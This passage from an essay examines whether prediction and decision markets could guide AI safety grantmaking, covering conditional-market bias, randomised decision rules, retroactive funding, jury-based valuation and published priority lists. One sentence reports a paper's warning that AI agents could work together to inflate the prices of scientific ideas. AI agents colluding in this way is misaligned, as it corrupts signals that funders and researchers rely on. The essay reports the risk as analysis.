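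FutureSearch's published forecasts for AI safety proposals show how serious this mistake could be. Of the seven proposals quoted earlier, a futarchy would have chosen the Tarbell Center, which had the highest chance of success with full funding. But the donation would add only 3 percentage points to Tarbell's chance, against 31 for ControlAI. A funder should therefore open two markets for each project, one that counts if the project gets the grant and one that counts if it doesn't, and look at the gap between their prices. Velora's *PIP-72*, a plan for an advisory trial at another cryptocurrency organisation, uses this gap and recommends a proposal only if it is at least 1%. GnosisDAO received a proposal to join Velora in running such trials.

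### A trial with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, worked on Optimism's trial and then ran its own with real money. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes the plan. From 7 to 11 July 2025, traders would forecast the deposits that each of four lending services would hold on Uniswap's blockchain a month later. The service with the highest forecast would get $100,000. Morpho won, according to Uniswap's *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025).

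*Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reported $70,000 in trading and average Morpho deposits of $207 million over 30 days. In its application, the Morpho Association had predicted $150 million without the grant. The $57 million difference would be an excellent return on $100,000, but the lower figure was the applicant's guess, and nobody can check it now that Morpho has had the money. The foundation had also committed $250,000 to Butter, the company that ran the markets, which is two and a half times the first market's grant. That overhead would look more reasonable for the planned second round, with two grants of $400,000.

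### Why a conditional price can mislead

A second market for the unfunded case helps only if conditional prices measure the effect of a grant. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that they don't, because a conditional price estimates what will happen if a decision is made and so also reflects whatever the decision reveals about the world. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are much less likely to die in a given year, but mainly because they tend to be richer, thinner and healthier, so betting that one of them will survive is a good bet even if the vitamin does nothing.

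The same could happen with Outcome C. Suppose Coefficient will fund a common incident-report format only if it hears privately that three AI developers are willing to adopt one. Traders who know about this condition will pay a high price for contracts on C, because a grant would signal that the developers were willing. Anyone who took the price as a measure of the grant's effect would conclude that the funding persuades the developers, when they were already willing to adopt the format.

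If the funder promises to follow the market, its private knowledge no longer affects the decision, but traders can still learn from one another. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. An ordinary coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trick coin always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel trades on the other coin.

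The ordinary coin is slightly better, but traders should pay more for the trick coin if somebody may discover its nature before the market closes. A trader who pays 90 cents for the trick coin can then profit without risking a loss. If the coin always lands heads, others will find out and bid the price up, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will make 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get the 90 cents back.

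Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market with real traders and play money, and promised to reveal the trick coin's nature 24 hours before the end. The price of the trick coin rose to about 90%.

The high price did no harm in that version, because the organiser chose a coin after the trick coin was revealed. The organiser would flip the trick coin if it always landed heads and the ordinary one otherwise, which gives heads about 84% of the time. Dynomight therefore described a second version, in which a daily random draw is equally likely to close the market or to reveal the trick coin. A contract on the trick coin is then worth about 74 cents. Half the time the market closes first, and the organiser flips the trick coin even though it is the worse one. With these coins, that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the trick coin would still be priced above 60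 cents if its chance of heads were as low as 43%.

Outcome B resembles the trick coin, since either some method for finding hidden objectives will work or none will. If a pilot result might arrive before the funder decides, the chance of good news will raise B's price but hardly change the price of a routine project like A. A funder who decided before the result came in would then tend to pick the speculative project for the wrong reason.

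Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can make everyone bid honestly. When trades are cancelled, traders get the same refund however the project would have done. So two traders who agree about how a project would do if the market funded it, but disagree about how it would have done otherwise, will make identical bids. A reader found an error in one of the proof's assumptions, which Dynomight corrected. Another pointed out that a funder doesn't need honest bids on every project, as long as the best project has the highest price. The two-coin example shows that the best option may not have the highest price, at least while news is still arriving.

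### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices would be badly biased in both versions of the coin market, but he traces the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody makes the decision. To avoid that sequence, he advises letting people with inside knowledge trade, so that the price includes what they know, and having the funder announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. If the time is uncertain, the funder can open a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the second coin market, traders could then choose waiting over either coin.

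In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests averaging prices over a short, publicly known period and paying extra for information just before it, so that news comes out early. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market has approved, because occasionally refusing a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. For a funder, this would mean randomly withholding about one in 20 approved grants. The funder would also learn how some promising projects do without the money, which Optimism couldn't learn from its trial.

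The Manifold newsletter rightly calls the coin market artificial, because real decisions rarely come with exact odds and a set date for new information. But research has plenty of scheduled news. Conferences announce their decisions on known dates, and a team applying for funding is often waiting for results from an experiment.

### Bids that trigger the decision

A commenter named So8res raised a different objection to Dynomight's argument. Suppose a coin probably has a 40% chance of heads and the organiser will flip it only if the price ends above 50 cents. Paying 45 cents can make sense, since the price will pass 50 only if other people have learned that heads is more likely. But suppose a trader accidentally pushes the price to 51 cents five minutes before the close. The flip is now likely to happen even though nobody has learned anything, so the trader should sell at once. In general,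 people should bid an option into first place only if they believe it is the best one.

Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second. Another commenter thought the problem would correct itself, because if too many traders bid on the trick coin hoping others will investigate it, nobody investigates, and a trader who does can make money. Dynomight replied that this treats traders as if they held the same beliefs, when the purpose of a market is to combine different ones.

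So8res's point should apply more strongly in a market with few traders, where any bid might change the decision. But the other traders in a small market are also less likely to have investigated anything, so a market of 20 safety researchers might produce fairly honest prices that contain little more information than a short survey would.

### Why every option needs a chance

Hanson's remedies deal with news that arrives too late. Geodesic relied on two of them, using the market to make the decision and letting the mentors trade. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) analyses another problem, which can arise even without news.

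In their example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives the first candidate a 60% chance and the second 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly corrects the first figure, the manager still hires the second candidate, so the correction is never scored and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by also claiming that the second candidate has only a 69% chance. The manager then hires the first candidate, and the expert earns a reward for correcting that candidate's forecast, which averages 0.01 points under the squared-penalty rule. The false forecast is never tested, and the manager has hired somebody with a 70% chance instead of 80%.

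Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by making the choice partly random and scaling up the scores for unlikely choices. Suppose the manager hires the leading candidate with a probability of 95% and the other with 5%. The expert's score for the person hired is divided by that person's probability of being hired, so a 5% candidate counts 20 times over. The expert's average reward is now:

| Forecast | If the expert is honest | If the expert lies about the second candidate |
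|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 5% × 20 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 95% × 1.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 5% × 20 × −0.0121 = −0.0121 |
| Total | 0.01 | −0.0021 |

Changing who gets hired no longer affects the reward for the first forecast, and the lie about the second now has a cost.

They also proved that every scoring rule needs the randomness. If an option has no chance of being chosen, nobody will test a forecast about it, so an expert can make any claim about it without penalty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders don't have to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

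Randomness means that the funder must sometimes pay for a project that traders expect to be worse, and the scaled-up scores can lead to enormous payouts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) mentions both problems, along with rewards that vary widely between forecasters.

Making bad choices rarer makes the payouts larger, because each payout is divided by the chance of choosing that option. If a funder would owe forecasters at most $1,000 before this scaling and has set aside $50,000 to pay them, each option needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen, since $1,000 divided by 2% is $50,000.

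| Number of options | Minimum chance for each | Highest possible chance for the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 96% |
| 9 | 2% | 84% |
| 40 | 2% | 22% |

The funder gives up little to keep forecasters honest when there are three options. With 40 options, the funder would choose something other than the favourite 78% of the time. To give the favourite a 90% chance, the funder would have to set aside $390,000 for forecasts that would normally pay out at most $1,000.

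The funder must also keep its promise to fund whichever project the draw picks. Chen, Kash and colleagues admit that a manager who says "I might hire the slower developer" isn't credible, because managers prefer faster ones. A grantmaker would similarly be tempted to back out if the draw picked a project that everybody thought was hopeless. Holding the draw in public would make that harder.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), by the same researchers, describes an alternative. A decision-maker can ask a single expert which option to take, and set the payment so that the expert earns the most by recommending the best one. This needs no randomness. But the decision-maker gets only one person's advice and no forecasts, so the method would suit a funder who already knows whom to trust.

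### Few traders with a stake in the answer

The 2011 proof assumes that experts care only about their scores. In AI safety, many people who know enough to trade would also be applying for the money. A researcher whose team could win a $2 million grant might willingly lose $5,000 bidding up the price of the team's project. Before Optimism's trial, joanbp worried in *Futarchy experiment* that forecasters would also back projects whose results were easy to hype, since they would profit from making their own predictions come true. An organiser replied that the further a price moves from a realistic value, the more other people can earn by correcting it.

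That defence works in ordinary prediction markets but is much weaker in conditional ones. Suppose someone pushes the price of a worthless project to 80 cents. A trader who bets against it and knocks it out of first place only gets a refund, because the funder cancels all trades on projects it doesn't fund. The trader earns money only if the manipulation works and the funder pays for the project. A second market for the case without the grant doesn't help much, since a trader who knows the project is worthless has no reason to think the price there is wrong.

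Small markets are also easy to move by accident. On Optimism's forum, one participant wrote that they had hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five, even though they had started with 100 play tokens when some others had 500. Another wrote that teams could easily coordinate support for their own projects, and a third suspected that many people had traded without understanding what their bets meant.

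Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even when nobody attempts it. In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers who merely suspected manipulation underused the information in market prices and chose worse policies as a result. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that people have to screen the proposals, because a clever proposer can raise a price without creating matching value. Conference organisers could do this, but screening takes the expert time that a market is supposed to save.

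Honest traders have little to gain. Suppose a funder will choose 4 of 40 projects, and a trader finds a contract priced at 50 cents that is worth 60. A $1,000 bet would make $200 on average if the funder chose that project, but the chance of that is only 10%, so the expected profit is $20. Few experts would spend a day reading a proposal for $20. If the funder chose the project, their money might also be tied up until the end of 2028. A funder could subsidise the market, but paying a few good forecasters directly would probably buy more information.

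Short deadlines would release the money sooner but make the measures worse. Geodesic could settle its first questions within seven months because it counted upvotes, but upvotes are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. Deposits are much closer to what Optimism wanted to measure, yet its traders' forecasts were still wrong by a factor of almost eight. A funder could instead pay out on a later verdict by expert judges, which would track the goal more closely but take longer.

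Conditional markets would work best on a shortlist. After the organisers ranked the outcomes, a funder could take three near the cutoff, where the estimates are too close to show which is best, and let traders forecast each one's chance of success with and without a grant. The funder could announce the decision time a week ahead, let the research teams trade under their own names, and hold a public draw that gives every outcome at least a 2% chance of being chosen. As with the funding lottery, choosing randomly among outcomes with such close estimates would do little harm.

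The funder could then combine the prices with the attendees' bids. Suppose Outcome B is worth $30 million, and market prices imply a 46% chance of B with a $20 million grant and a 5% chance without one. The grant adds 41 percentage points, worth $12.3 million, or about 62 cents per dollar granted. That is too low to justify the grant, although B would return $1.50 per dollar if the money were certain to produce it.

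## Markets on how research will later be judged

The $30 million value for Outcome B comes from the attendees' bids and can't be checked with a conditional market. A contract on whether a team finds the planted objectives can settle on the day of the trial, but one on how much the method lowers the risk of catastrophe can never settle, because nobody will see what would have happened without the method.

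Traders could instead bet on how careful judges will value research outcomes. Suppose five experts each need six hours to value an outcome, at $150 an hour. Valuing all 40 outcomes on a list would cost $180,000. The organisers could open a market on each outcome's valuation, draw five outcomes at random, pay the experts $22,500 to value those, and cancel all trades on the other 35. Traders wouldn't know in advance which five the experts would value, so they would have a reason to price all 40 carefully.

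Vitalik Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, called this "distilled human judgement" in 2024, according to Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*. The random draw uses only experts' time here, because they can value an outcome before anyone has tried to achieve it. In a conditional market, the draw is much more expensive because the funder must sometimes pay for a project that traders think is poor.

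### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small test of the idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation. Forecasters predicted how likely she would think each claim was to be true after researching it for about 45 minutes. She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims, chosen at random.

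The combined forecast of 19 people from the organisers' network scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's first guesses, which took her three minutes each, scored about as badly as giving that event a 5% chance. Paid online workers did no better than her guesses, but they didn't know who the judge was.

The 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly, before counting the organisers' time. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If every forecaster cost the same, two would have cost about an eighth as much as she did. But the first person to forecast was often one of the best, so two forecasters picked at random would probably do worse.

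### How Deep Funding values software

Deep Funding uses the idea to divide donations among the open-source projects that the Ethereum blockchain network depends on. Like safety research, this software benefits people who never paid for it. Ethereum uses some projects directly, and those rely on thousands of others, far too many for a jury to value one by one.

Jurors look at two projects at a time and say which is more valuable to Ethereum, and by how many times. A computer then finds the set of weights, adding up to 100%, that best fits all the answers. One way to do this is to minimise the total of these squared errors:

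> error = log(weight of first project ÷ weight of second) − log(juror's ratio)

In an invented example, jurors say that outcome B is worth 5 times as much as outcome A, A is worth twice as much as outcome C, and B is worth 20 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that B is worth only 10 times as much as C, which conflicts with the third. The best fit raises the first two ratios and lowers the third by the same factor, giving about 6.3, 2.5 and 15.9. B then gets 82% of the weight, A 13% and C 5%.

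In Deep Funding's first version, developers entered computer models that proposed a weight for every project, and the models closest to the jurors' answers won prizes. This gave developers a reason to enter many models in the hope that one would come close by chance. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a market that would replace the contest. Each project has a token that pays one cent for each percentage point of weight the jury gives the project. A trader who expects a weight of 20% and can buy the token for 15 cents expects to make 5 cents. Donations follow the prices, except for projects the jury has checked, where the jury's verdict takes precedence.

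The jury would mostly check projects whose prices had moved a lot, or whose weights somebody had paid to challenge. That may deter manipulation, but a price can be stable and wrong if everyone makes the same mistake. Yeung and colleagues argue that traders will price every item if they can't tell which ones the jury will check, and random checks would fit that argument better.

### What the jurors could and couldn't compare

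Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons for Deep Funding. When two jurors judged the same pair of projects that Ethereum uses directly, they picked the same winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. For the components that those projects rely on, they agreed 89% of the time. Both samples were small, at 60 and 28 pairs. The components ranged from essential libraries to minor tools, so many of those comparisons were easy. A funder choosing between similar outcomes near a cutoff should expect agreement closer to 63%.

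*Lessons from Building Verdict*, a 2026 account by the developer of Deep Funding's second jury app, reports that the typical juror in the first round called one project 5 times as valuable as the other. The weights that best fit all the answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. The developer concluded that jurors exaggerate differences about threefold.

Disagreement among jurors could explain most of that gap, even if no juror exaggerated. If 72% of jurors say that one project is worth 5 times as much as another, and 28% say the reverse, two jurors picked at random will disagree 40% of the time, which is the rate the developer found. The best-fitting ratio would be about 2, because the opposing answers partly cancel out.

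A few answers were extreme. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and the app never showed the juror that result. Squaring the errors gives such answers great influence, because an answer wrong by a factor of 999 incurs about 99 times the penalty of one wrong by a factor of 2. Deep Funding's market uses a Huber loss instead, which grows more slowly for large errors. If the slower growth began at a factor of 2, the penalty for the larger error would be only 19 times that for the smaller one.

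The first app asked project maintainers to compare an essential library with a formatting tool, or with components that their project didn't really use. The developer called the task "absurd" and used AI to cut 13,099 links between projects and components to 5,314 meaningful ones. The new app shows each maintainer a table of components with weights that AI has already filled in, and the maintainer corrects the mistakes. Pomeranz's organisers should likewise remove outcomes that nobody would fund before asking people to compare the rest.

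The AI weights used to fill in the answers also set the market's opening prices. If traders and maintainers both leave a weight unchanged, the market will look accurate even if the AI system was wrong. Organisers could test for this by giving some judges a blank table.

Only about 20 jurors finished the whole process on the new app, despite publicity from Buterin. The best answers came from sessions in which an organiser sat down with a maintainer. Such sessions would be easier to arrange at a conference, since the experts would already be there.

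### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros, an organisation that settles online disputes with juries, tried a similar market with real money in March 2026. The judge was Clément Lesaege, its chief technology officer and one of Deep Funding's designers. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports that 113 people traded on how he would rate 16 films from 0 to 100, though he watched only five of them. A contract paid 76 cents if he gave the film 76.

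| Film | Reason for watching it | Market estimate | Lesaege's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Top three in the market | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Top three in the market | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Top three in the market | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's predictions were off by 32 points on average. Guessing 50 for every film would have been off by 22. The market also ranked films an average of 2.4 places from their true rank, the largest possible average error for five films. Kleros notes that the market did better than the film site Criticker, whose predictions were off by 38 points. ChatGPT's predictions were off by 19 points when it had access to its memory of Lesaege's tastes, and by about 42 when it didn't.

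Traders seem to have misunderstood the scale. The ratings were percentiles among films that Lesaege had already rated, and he was more likely to have rated films he liked, so an average film would score well below 50. The choice of films made the result look worse. Three of the five were chosen only because they had the highest prices, and the highest prices are the most likely to be overestimates (the optimizer's curse). Only *Judge Dredd* was chosen at random, and one film can't show whether the other prices were accurate.

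Organisers could avoid both problems by publishing the judges' verdicts on a few sample outcomes before trading starts, and by randomly selecting every outcome that settles a bet.

### Paying for research after it succeeds

Retroactive funding uses the same kind of bet to pay for work. A funder promises to buy successful projects at a price that judges will set after the work is done. Investors cover the costs now in return for a share of that price, so they profit if they predict the judges well.

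In 2023 Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and the market site Manifold tried this with 18 small projects related to forecasting. Investors put in $33,220. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered the median valuation. Only one project was worth more than its investors had paid, a university course on reasoning that an investor had bought for $300 and the judges valued at $7,500. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, so three of the 18 made a profit. The organisers put the total value between $21,125 and $31,125, or 64 to 94 cents per dollar invested.

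The judges agreed fairly well about the course, and most valued it at $5,000 to $10,000. But Alexander roughly estimated that it might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to donate to or work for good causes. He distrusted that figure, partly because the same reasoning would make every educational project look far better than anything else.

The judges disagreed much more about a project by Devansh Mehta, who was building a market in the results of Indian journalism. Four judges recommended low amounts, and the fifth recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000, but the fifth judge's recommendation alone raised the mean to at least $10,000. Mehta's project wasn't finished, so the judges had to predict its success, which is what retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. Alexander offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Mehta went on to help design Deep Funding.

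A more serious flaw of retroactive funding for safety research is that investors share in the gains but not in the harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $15 million of harm. On average it does $2.5 million of harm, but investors receive either $10 million or nothing, so it is worth $5 million to them. Judges could reduce the incentive to fund such projects by refusing to pay for any that were too risky when they started, even if they turned out well.

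### Agendas that one person will judge

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wanted markets that would help researchers choose what to work on. Most AI markets were about when AI would reach some level of ability, but Wentworth was more interested in what researchers would later wish they had paid attention to. A Manifold user called tailcalled responded with four markets, which *AI research program prediction markets* introduces. Each is about whether tailcalled will think, four years later, that a research programme has achieved something important.

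One of them, tailcalled's market on Natural Abstractions, is about Wentworth's own programme, which studies whether all intelligent systems come to use the same basic concepts. The price was 27% in September 2024. The market was due to settle in October 2026, but there is no known report of the result. One trader offered to bet heavily against the programme but first wanted to know how tailcalled, the judge, currently felt about it. Betting on that basis could make money, but the bets would reflect the judge's views more than the merits of the research. The judge also planned to ask researchers for advice, possibly including Wentworth.

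The price depends heavily on what tailcalled considers important. When a commenter asked how many important results to expect, tailcalled's gut feeling was 2.2 across the four programmes. A stricter judge would lower all four prices without changing which programme looked best. Having the judge rank the programmes instead could keep the judge's strictness from affecting the prices.

On Manifold, the person who opens a market can trade in it and decides how it settles. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that markets on whether people will meet their own goals overestimate how often they do. If researchers opened markets on their own projects, funders should expect the prices to be too high.

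### Markets without a judge

*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a way to run a play-money market on a scientific hypothesis without a judge. Traders can post evidence in a chat. When trading stops, a random draw decides which side wins, with a probability equal to the final price. If the price is 70 cents, "yes" wins 70% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Traders could then receive real rewards in proportion to the play money they end up with.

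These markets can reward honesty if people expect one another to trade on the evidence. Suppose the price is 40 cents, and a researcher has unpublished data that would persuade everyone the chance is 70%. The researcher buys contracts at 40 cents and then posts the data. The price rises to 70 cents, so each contract now pays 70 cents on average, a gain of 30 cents. If the researcher kept the data secret, other traders would have no reason to move the price.

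The chat matters because people's probabilities may not show what evidence they have. Suppose a result has three equally likely explanations. One expert can rule out the second and another can rule out the third, so each gives the first a 50% chance. If each assumes the other has the same evidence, they will both stay at 50%, but if they share their evidence, they will know that the first explanation is right.

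The theory assumes that traders can verify real evidence and will ignore claims they can't check. Osipov and Osipov did not test it with people. If a fashionable idea reached 90 cents without good evidence, it would win 90% of the time, so sceptics who bet against it would usually lose. AI agents could make this worse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that they could work together to push up the prices of scientific ideas.

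*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses the last forecaster in place of a judge. People make forecasts in turn, and after each one the market has a small chance of ending. Most forecasters earn more the closer they came to the final forecast, while the last few receive a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the final forecast should contain the most information. Like Aumann's agreement theorem, the paper's proof applies to perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions.

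Experiments have been more encouraging than these assumptions suggest. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* found that markets of this general kind were practically as accurate as ordinary ones. An earlier paper with the same title (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) suggests why. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed, so they answer it honestly. But a researcher whose funding depends on the price has a reason to trade dishonestly, and without an outside verdict, nobody can count on profiting from correcting the price.

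Another design settles the question with evidence that traders submit. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of deciding which AI model is best at a task. Traders submit test questions as well as bets, and a language model checks the questions. Once enough questions have arrived, a random draw picks the winning model, with better odds for models that answered more questions correctly. This might work for comparing two methods of finding hidden objectives, but no set of test questions can show how much Outcome C is worth.

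### Biased judges and visible prices

Traders who bet on a jury's verdict will copy the jurors' mistakes, as forecasters do when they are scored against a panel's cost estimates. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' names until trading ends, so that traders can't adjust their bets for individual jurors' biases. Traders can still anticipate a bias that most potential jurors share. If nearly everyone in the field overrates interpretability, traders will overprice it whoever is on the jury.

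Judges who see the prices may also be influenced by them. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, but would pay 40 cents if the panel judged without seeing the price. A trader could make 20 cents by betting against it. If the panel moves halfway towards the price, the contract pays 50 cents and the profit falls to 10. If the panel copies the price, nobody gains by correcting it. In the test with Van Nostrand, the organisers gave her the forecasters' sources but removed their opinions and probabilities. She saw the forecasts only after reaching her verdicts, and she didn't change any of her verdicts afterwards.

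A panel in 2030 could see evidence that isn't available now, such as whether AI companies used the method from Outcome B and whether it worked on newer models. But it couldn't see which catastrophes the method had prevented, and it might dismiss sensible precautions that turned out not to be needed. Traders would also be paid only if the panel met, so they would have no reason to care how useful an outcome would be in futures where a catastrophe stopped the panel from meeting. Those are the futures that safety funders most want to change.

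### A second panel for the conference

A panel that meets within weeks of the conference would avoid the long wait. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a way to reward forecasts of such a panel's answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the real results, another for forecasts close to those of an expert panel, and a third only by lottery.

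On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a broader measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting real results. The panel's experts were also competing to predict the real results, so people who matched the panel were likely to be accurate. A panel valuing Outcome B would not be tested against real results in this way.

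In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would change the number of American Covid deaths. The study ranked the policies even though nobody could observe their true effects, which is close to what Pomeranz wants. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the same method for judging ways to reduce existential risk.

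Forecasters may leave something they know out of their estimates if they doubt that the panel will find it. Karger and colleagues note that if each panel member has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, a panel of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A panel of five would miss it 59% of the time. The organisers could address this by giving the panel the forecasters' evidence but not their estimates.

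The conference attendees could bid on all 40 outcomes, while forecasters who haven't seen the bids predict how a second panel would value each one. The organisers would then draw five outcomes at random and ask the panel, made up of five experts who didn't attend, to value them without seeing the bids or the forecasts. The closest forecasters would win prizes.

If the attendees value Outcome B at $30 million but the forecasters expect the panel to value it at $12 million, B's return at a cost of $20 million falls from $1.50 per dollar to 60 cents. The organisers could then ask the panel to examine B as well, but they should count its verdict towards the prizes only if B was in the random draw. Otherwise forecasters would learn that surprising estimates get checked more often than ordinary ones.

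## Existing priority lists and their usefulness

The conference and a second panel would both cost money. Earlier lists can give organisers some idea of what they would get for it. Two groups have ranked AI security or safety research by importance and difficulty. Medical researchers have made hundreds of priority lists, and a few have checked what funders did with them.

### Ranking AI security work by importance and effort

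*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, describes the exercise closest to Pomeranz's. It covers protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND, a policy research organisation, invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five of them. They drew up a list of 60 possible projects from these interviews.

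Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop. They added ideas, and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 68 projects. The experts privately rated each project's importance from 1 to 5 before discussing their reasons. Later, seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. As in Pomeranz's plan, different people supplied the values and the costs. Gekker and colleagues combined the figures like this:

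> cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. The formula gives every project in an area an equal share of the credit, so a project that joins three others gets a quarter. But a fourth project might add almost nothing if the first three are about to succeed.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of their scoring guide. This changes which projects rank highest. A project rated 5, 3 and 3 averages 34 on the new scale, while a project rated 4, 4 and 4 averages 10. On the original scale, the second project ranked higher, with an average of 4 against 3.67.

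A steep scale isn't necessarily wrong, since the researchers in Sempere's studies thought that the best work was worth vastly more than the rest. But it gives one enthusiast great influence. These are six of the 20 areas with published scores:

| Area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A hub for AI security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
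| Specifications for red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A risk-management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data and models while in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The hub ranks first on cost-effectiveness because of a single rating. Its published average and standard deviation are possible only if 12 people rated it and exactly one of them gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75, and its cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

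The denominator of the cost-effectiveness formula also influenced the ranking much more than importance did. Dividing an area's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives this denominator, which is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. It varies about 500-fold across the 20 areas, while importance varies only about fivefold. The list of cost-effective areas therefore consists mostly of easy projects that few people are working on.

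The published top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness share only two areas. These are information sharing, which the researchers made by merging three related areas, and the risk framework for agents. By the original scores, only auditing protocols ranked in both top tens, since the risk framework came eleventh on importance. But the published cost-effectiveness list leaves out auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score, so a funder who read only that list would miss one of the best candidates.

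Some authors could profit from the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the method. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and acknowledge that several recommendations could expand the market for these companies' services. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, two of Irregular's lines of business, ranked second and third on cost-effectiveness.

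RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers who had no financial interest in the recommendations, and asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the conclusions. This kind of review can catch a weak argument, but it can't show how the scores would have differed if neutral people had run the exercise. Comparing scores with and without the raters who had a stake would have been more informative, and the same comparison would be useful for Pomeranz's bids.

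According to the paper's methods appendix, the experts came largely through professional networks, the groups were small, and the steep scale may amplify extreme ratings. The researchers also could not include confidential projects in their counts of existing efforts. They describe these counts as the least influential of the three inputs, but if they found no existing efforts in an area and missed one, that area's score is twice what it should be.

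None of the areas is a verifiable outcome. A government could publish a deterrence strategy that doesn't work, and two experts who rated the idea a 5 may have imagined different strategies. After the ranking, specialists wrote a few pages on each area, describing possible projects and signs of success. Pomeranz proposes that attendees agree on the wording before bidding, so that everyone bids on the same thing.

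### A survey of 105 research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers about 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 (about 10%) replied. Each respondent rated about five areas on average, choosing from topics they knew well.

Respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

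- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25, leaving out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for either statement. Research on forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow scored highest, at 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth with 19.70, and its score is more reliable because it had nine ratings for each statement.

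One respondent worried that work in the winning area could also speed up AI development and cancel out its safety benefits. The scale had no negative values, so a respondent who thought an area harmful could rate it no lower than 1.

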